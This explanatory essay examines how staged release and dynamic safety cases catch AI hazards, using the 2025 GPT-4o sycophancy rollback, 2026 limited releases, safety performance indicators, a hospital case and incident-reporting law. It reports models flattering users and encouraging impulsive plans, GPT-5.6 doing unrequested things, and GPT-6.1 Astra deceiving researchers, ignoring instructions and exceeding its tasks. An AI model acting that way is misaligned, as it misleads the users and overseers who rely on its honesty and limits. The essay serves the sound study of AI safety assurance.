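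Those weeks are long enough to reveal only harms that appear quickly. Suppose an AI companion gradually isolates one user in 10,000, and the harm takes 60 days to become visible. A stage with 30,000 users would probably reveal it, but only after those 60 days. If the developer sees no harm in the first week and expands to 30 million users, about 3,000 people will be on the way to harm before the first cases appear. Starting with more users would not have made the first week more informative, because no case could have appeared by then. Among the new drugs that had a safety event after approval, the median time to the first one was 4.2 years.

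Some conditions also occur only at certain times. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter safety, and a chatbot released in July has not yet been used by students during exams. Attackers also need time to find weaknesses. A developer should therefore set a minimum length for each stage before it begins, based on which of the harms the stage is supposed to reveal takes longest to appear. If the developer replaces the model every six months, no version will complete a full year of use without incident.

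If the early users are employees and enthusiasts, they probably use a model differently from the general public, and they may forgive or work around failures that would harm someone else. Choosing early users at random makes the early record a better guide to later stages.

A few hazards exist only at full scale, so a small trial cannot reveal them however long it lasts. Koopman's example is a power cut that makes all of a city's robotaxis request help at once, when there are too few remote assistants to respond. In a pilot with ten cars, the assistants would have answered every request. The company could rehearse the surge in advance only if somebody had already thought of it.

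## What has staged release of AI models revealed, and how should a safety case respond to a surprise?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of an AI release that went wrong, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

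### The update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

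Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. The company had to choose between their unease and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but underappreciated it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not reached the release process.

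The cause was harder to foresee. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The problem was emergent in the engineers' sense because it came from the combination. OpenAI said in its first statement, which a user reproduced on the company's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

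The A/B test was misleading because people tend to like flattery. Suppose a sycophantic update has a 95% chance of pleasing the test users, and an ordinary good update has a 70% chance. On Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, a favourable result has a weight of (0.70 − 0.95) / (0.70 + 0.95), or about −0.15, as evidence that the update is not sycophantic. This is negative, so the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy.

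OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the sycophantic update in advance because it expected users to notice little change.

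### Limited releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the group included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 others. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and later extended it to about 150 more organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to strengthen their software.

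Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of a hazard it had already identified. The early users were looking for flaws in their own code, and the model found thousands of serious ones. They might also have noticed something unexpected about the model, but that was not their job. According to a headline on the news aggregator Feedbagel, unauthorised users also reached Mythos. If that is right, the access list failed, and any safety argument that relied on it was weaker than it looked.

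The successor, Mythos 5, also went only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company had to take the model offline because of US export controls and later restored it for some American organisations. This shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model from a small group, but not that the group had discovered anything.

OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, after two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. The preview was meant to test the model's security before more people could use it.

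OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The card opens with the six most important things to know about the model's safety and credits none of them to the preview partners. The closest to a surprise is that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to do things the user had not asked for, though it still did so rarely. OpenAI found this in its own tests on coding tasks.

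Neither release has produced a clear public example of the first users finding an unlisted hazard. This is weak evidence that the models had no unlisted hazards. Twenty companies using a model for work over two weeks would probably notice if it deleted their files, but they would be unlikely to find out how it affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. GPT-6 Astra's first stage was shorter still. OpenAI released it to selected organisations in early September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

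### Finding problems before release

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, the company said (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

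These hazards were already known, and OpenAI had reported a mild form of the last one in GPT-5.6 two months earlier. The effect of a bad test result had changed since GPT-4o. In April 2025, the company used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they seldom blocked a launch. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it. The shelving is good evidence that a developer will act on a hazard once it has a test for it and lets a failed test stop a release, but it provides little evidence about hazards that have no test.

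OpenAI can also look for problems in ordinary use before anyone uses a new model, by running a deployment simulation. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's final reply and has the new model write another. Software then labels the new replies. For GPT-5.6, the simulation predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy and that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI simulated a model already in use and compared the estimates with that model's real record, they were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

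A simulation like this would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery if one of the labels had been "sycophantic". Without that label, the software would have classified thousands of flattering replies as acceptable. The method also replaces only the last reply, so it cannot show how a conversation develops when the new model writes every reply.

### Harm that takes longer to surface

Concern about sycophancy continued after the April 2025 update, which lasted less than a week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

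In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that the company released it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Other families and users have since sued, some alleging that the chatbot encouraged delusions. These allegations do not establish whether ChatGPT causes such harm, or how often.

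If the allegations are true, a short first stage would have been very unlikely to reveal the problem. Some people develop delusions without ever using a chatbot, so a developer would have to show that its users do so more often. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has such an episode each year and a chatbot raises the rate by a tenth. In a release with 50,000 users, the chatbot would cause about one extra episode every two years. Researchers would have to follow about 16 million users and 16 million similar non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ChatGPT has enough users for such a study, but OpenAI does not see most people's medical records.

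Staged release is therefore good at finding problems that are frequent, quick to appear and visible in the conversation itself. The problem with the GPT-4o update had all these properties, yet it went unnoticed in the small A/B test and was found only in the full release. Staged release can miss problems that are rare, slow to appear, visible only outside the chat, or pleasant for the user at the time.

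### Naming the observations that would void the case

If the owners of a safety case do not state in advance what would prove it wrong, they can explain away each bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's statement that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The evaluators welcomed this but wanted to know what would make an update necessary.

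UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, takes a more precise approach by requiring safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that an indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the argument. For example, the share of pedestrians a camera misses, say 1%, becomes an indicator when engineers state how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for.

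When incidents are rare, an indicator with a threshold high enough to avoid most false alarms can miss a real problem for a long time. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. After the fleet has driven that far, a single incident doesn't show that the rate is too high, because a fleet that exactly meets the target has a 63% chance of at least one. It has only a 2% chance of four or more, so four would be a reasonable threshold. But if the true rate is three times the target, the fleet will still have fewer than four incidents about 65% of the time.

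For this reason, UL 4600 does not accept indicators that only count accidents. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish these lagging indicators from leading ones, which give warning before a loss. One leading indicator is how often a car's emergency fallback switches on when it should not. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the operator can revise the safety case, change the system, or restrict its use, for example by lowering speeds or even grounding the fleet.

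They also point out that a claim can be false while every indicator attached to it looks fine. This seriously limits the indicators' use for unlisted hazards, because engineers attach them to the claims they have thought of. They propose a second layer of monitors, called meta-SPIs. The most useful one goes off when a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. Others go off when violations arrive faster than staff can analyse them, when nobody can find the cause, or when the same violation recurs after a fix.

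If OpenAI had used the first of these monitors in April 2025, the alarm would have gone off by Sunday, when users were complaining and the behaviour tests still looked good. It would have shown that the tests as a group had a gap, which is a reason to examine more than sycophancy, but it would not have identified the hazard in advance. Ratiu and colleagues call their set of monitors incomplete, and they had not yet validated it in practice.

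### Safety cases that change with the system

Engineers traditionally finish the argument before a system enters service. If they have to change it afterwards, the argument was invalid to begin with, as Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) note in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) had already proposed an alternative, a safety case that keeps changing as evidence from operation arrives, so that its owners can act before an accident.

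Cârlan and colleagues extended the idea to frontier AI in 2024. According to *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Cârlan's team links the claims in a safety case to live measurements through safety performance indicators and "Checkable Safety Arguments". Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, think it is infeasible to list every hazard of an AI system before it operates. They want the argument's credibility to depend more on how well it adapts than on whether it was once exhaustive.

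They offer a template for the claim that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The developer shows that:

- the update followed a formal procedure and can be reversed;
- the new version does not perform significantly worse than the old one on safety tests;
- the indicators stay within limits set in advance;
- somebody reviewed and approved the revised safety case.

The GPT-4o update might well have met all four conditions on the day of its release. OpenAI could reverse it, the test results looked good, and the company had approved it. The template organises the evidence, but the comparison covers only what the tests measure.

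The comparison can also be too weak to detect an increase in the hazards it does cover. Suppose the old version gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 conversations and the new one in 3 in 1,000. A test with 1,000 conversations for each would usually find no statistically significant difference, and the update would pass. A safer rule would require evidence that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin. Lee and colleagues use this stricter standard when they compare an AI system with whatever people used before it.

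A safety case can become invalid even when its owner has changed nothing. Many companies build products on a model that another company runs, and Lee and colleagues point out that the model may change without notice. Anyone whose safety case relied on how ChatGPT behaved in April 2025 had no warning of the update. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also advises developers to revise a case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards, or when the steps of an attack that don't involve AI become easier.

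Making an argument easy to revise is somewhat risky, because a developer under pressure can respond to each alarm by relaxing the threshold, and the case will then always appear valid. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, says the argument must never be invalid while the vehicles are in use. To meet that standard, a developer would have to restrict the system before arguing about the threshold. The developer should also keep old versions of the case, so that a reviewer can see how often the thresholds have moved and in which direction.

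### One surprise, from report to decision

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI model to summarise patients' records for doctors. The safety case lists false statements and leaks of private data as hazards. It relies on staff to report serious errors, and they report none in the first 50,000 summaries. Then a nurse finds that a summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, which is recorded only in a scanned letter.

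1. **Limit the harm.** The safety manager switches off summaries for all patients with scanned documents that morning. Their doctors go back to reading the full record, as they did a year earlier. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends weighing the risk of a change against the risk of making no change, and here the old method is slow but familiar.
2. **Find the people affected.** The group had produced 4,000 summaries for patients whose allergies appear only in scans. Staff check 400 of these at random and find 12 omissions, or 3%. That suggests about 120 in total, and probably between 60 and 210. They then check the other 3,600, because each omission could still hurt somebody.
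3. **Mark the claims that have failed.** The claim that summaries include every critical fact is false. The claim that staff report serious errors is also in trouble, since they reported 1 omission out of about 120. With perfect reporting, 50,000 summaries without a reported error would have limited the rate of serious errors to about 6 per 100,000. If staff report only 1 error in 120, the limit is about 720 per 100,000.
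4. **Ask why the search missed it.** The developer had tested the model on records from one hospital, which had typed up all its old letters. The outside reviewers had used the same records.
5. **Ask what else that search would miss.** Staff look for other facts that appear only in scans, and find summaries that omit a patient's refusal of resuscitation. They also list other ways in which the test hospital was unusual. It had few patients whose notes were in a foreign language, so the developer tests those next.
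6. **Decide.** The group resumes summaries only for patients without scanned documents or foreign-language notes, and software outside the model enforces the restriction. A pharmacist now checks 200 random summaries a week. If 1% of summaries contain a serious error, this gives an 87% chance of finding one in the first week. Two such errors in a month will switch the system off until the group has reviewed the case.

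The quickest response would have been to add an allergy test and carry on. That would have fixed the error the nurse found, but not the missing resuscitation decisions or the unreliable reporting. The third step has the widest effect because the safety case had relied on staff reports for every serious error, and the claims based on those reports now need other evidence.

The same questions apply to GPT-4o. A test for sycophancy addresses the reported problem, but an A/B test that measures approval would also miss other behaviour that people enjoy but that may harm them, such as false confidence or encouragement to rely on the chatbot instead of friends. OpenAI's decision to let testers' unease block a launch is the broader fix, because testers can feel uneasy about a problem that nobody has named.

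### What developers must report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter reporting deadline in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it.

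| Rules | Deadline for the report | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents", of four kinds |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents in which the model was involved |

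California's four kinds of incident are injury or death after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

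This is another list of hazards, and new kinds of harm can fall outside it. The GPT-4o update would not have counted as a critical safety incident. Delusions that developed in thousands of separate conversations would not count either, because no single incident would be large enough. The European rules come closer to covering these harms because they include serious harm to one person's health, but the company still has to learn that its model was involved.

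Under the Californian law, the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. A regulator could reduce the incentive to monitor poorly by asking how each company found its incidents. If outsiders found most of them, the company's own monitoring is probably missing others.

These reports will rarely help to contain an incident, because a developer can usually withdraw a model sooner than the law requires it to report. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the GPT-4o update within a week. The reports are more useful to other developers, whose own searches for hazards may have the same gap. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary without company names. A developer that reads about a new kind of incident there can check whether its own hazard list includes it, and if not, why not. The EU Code goes further and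 requires a company to update its safety report on a model when it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds.
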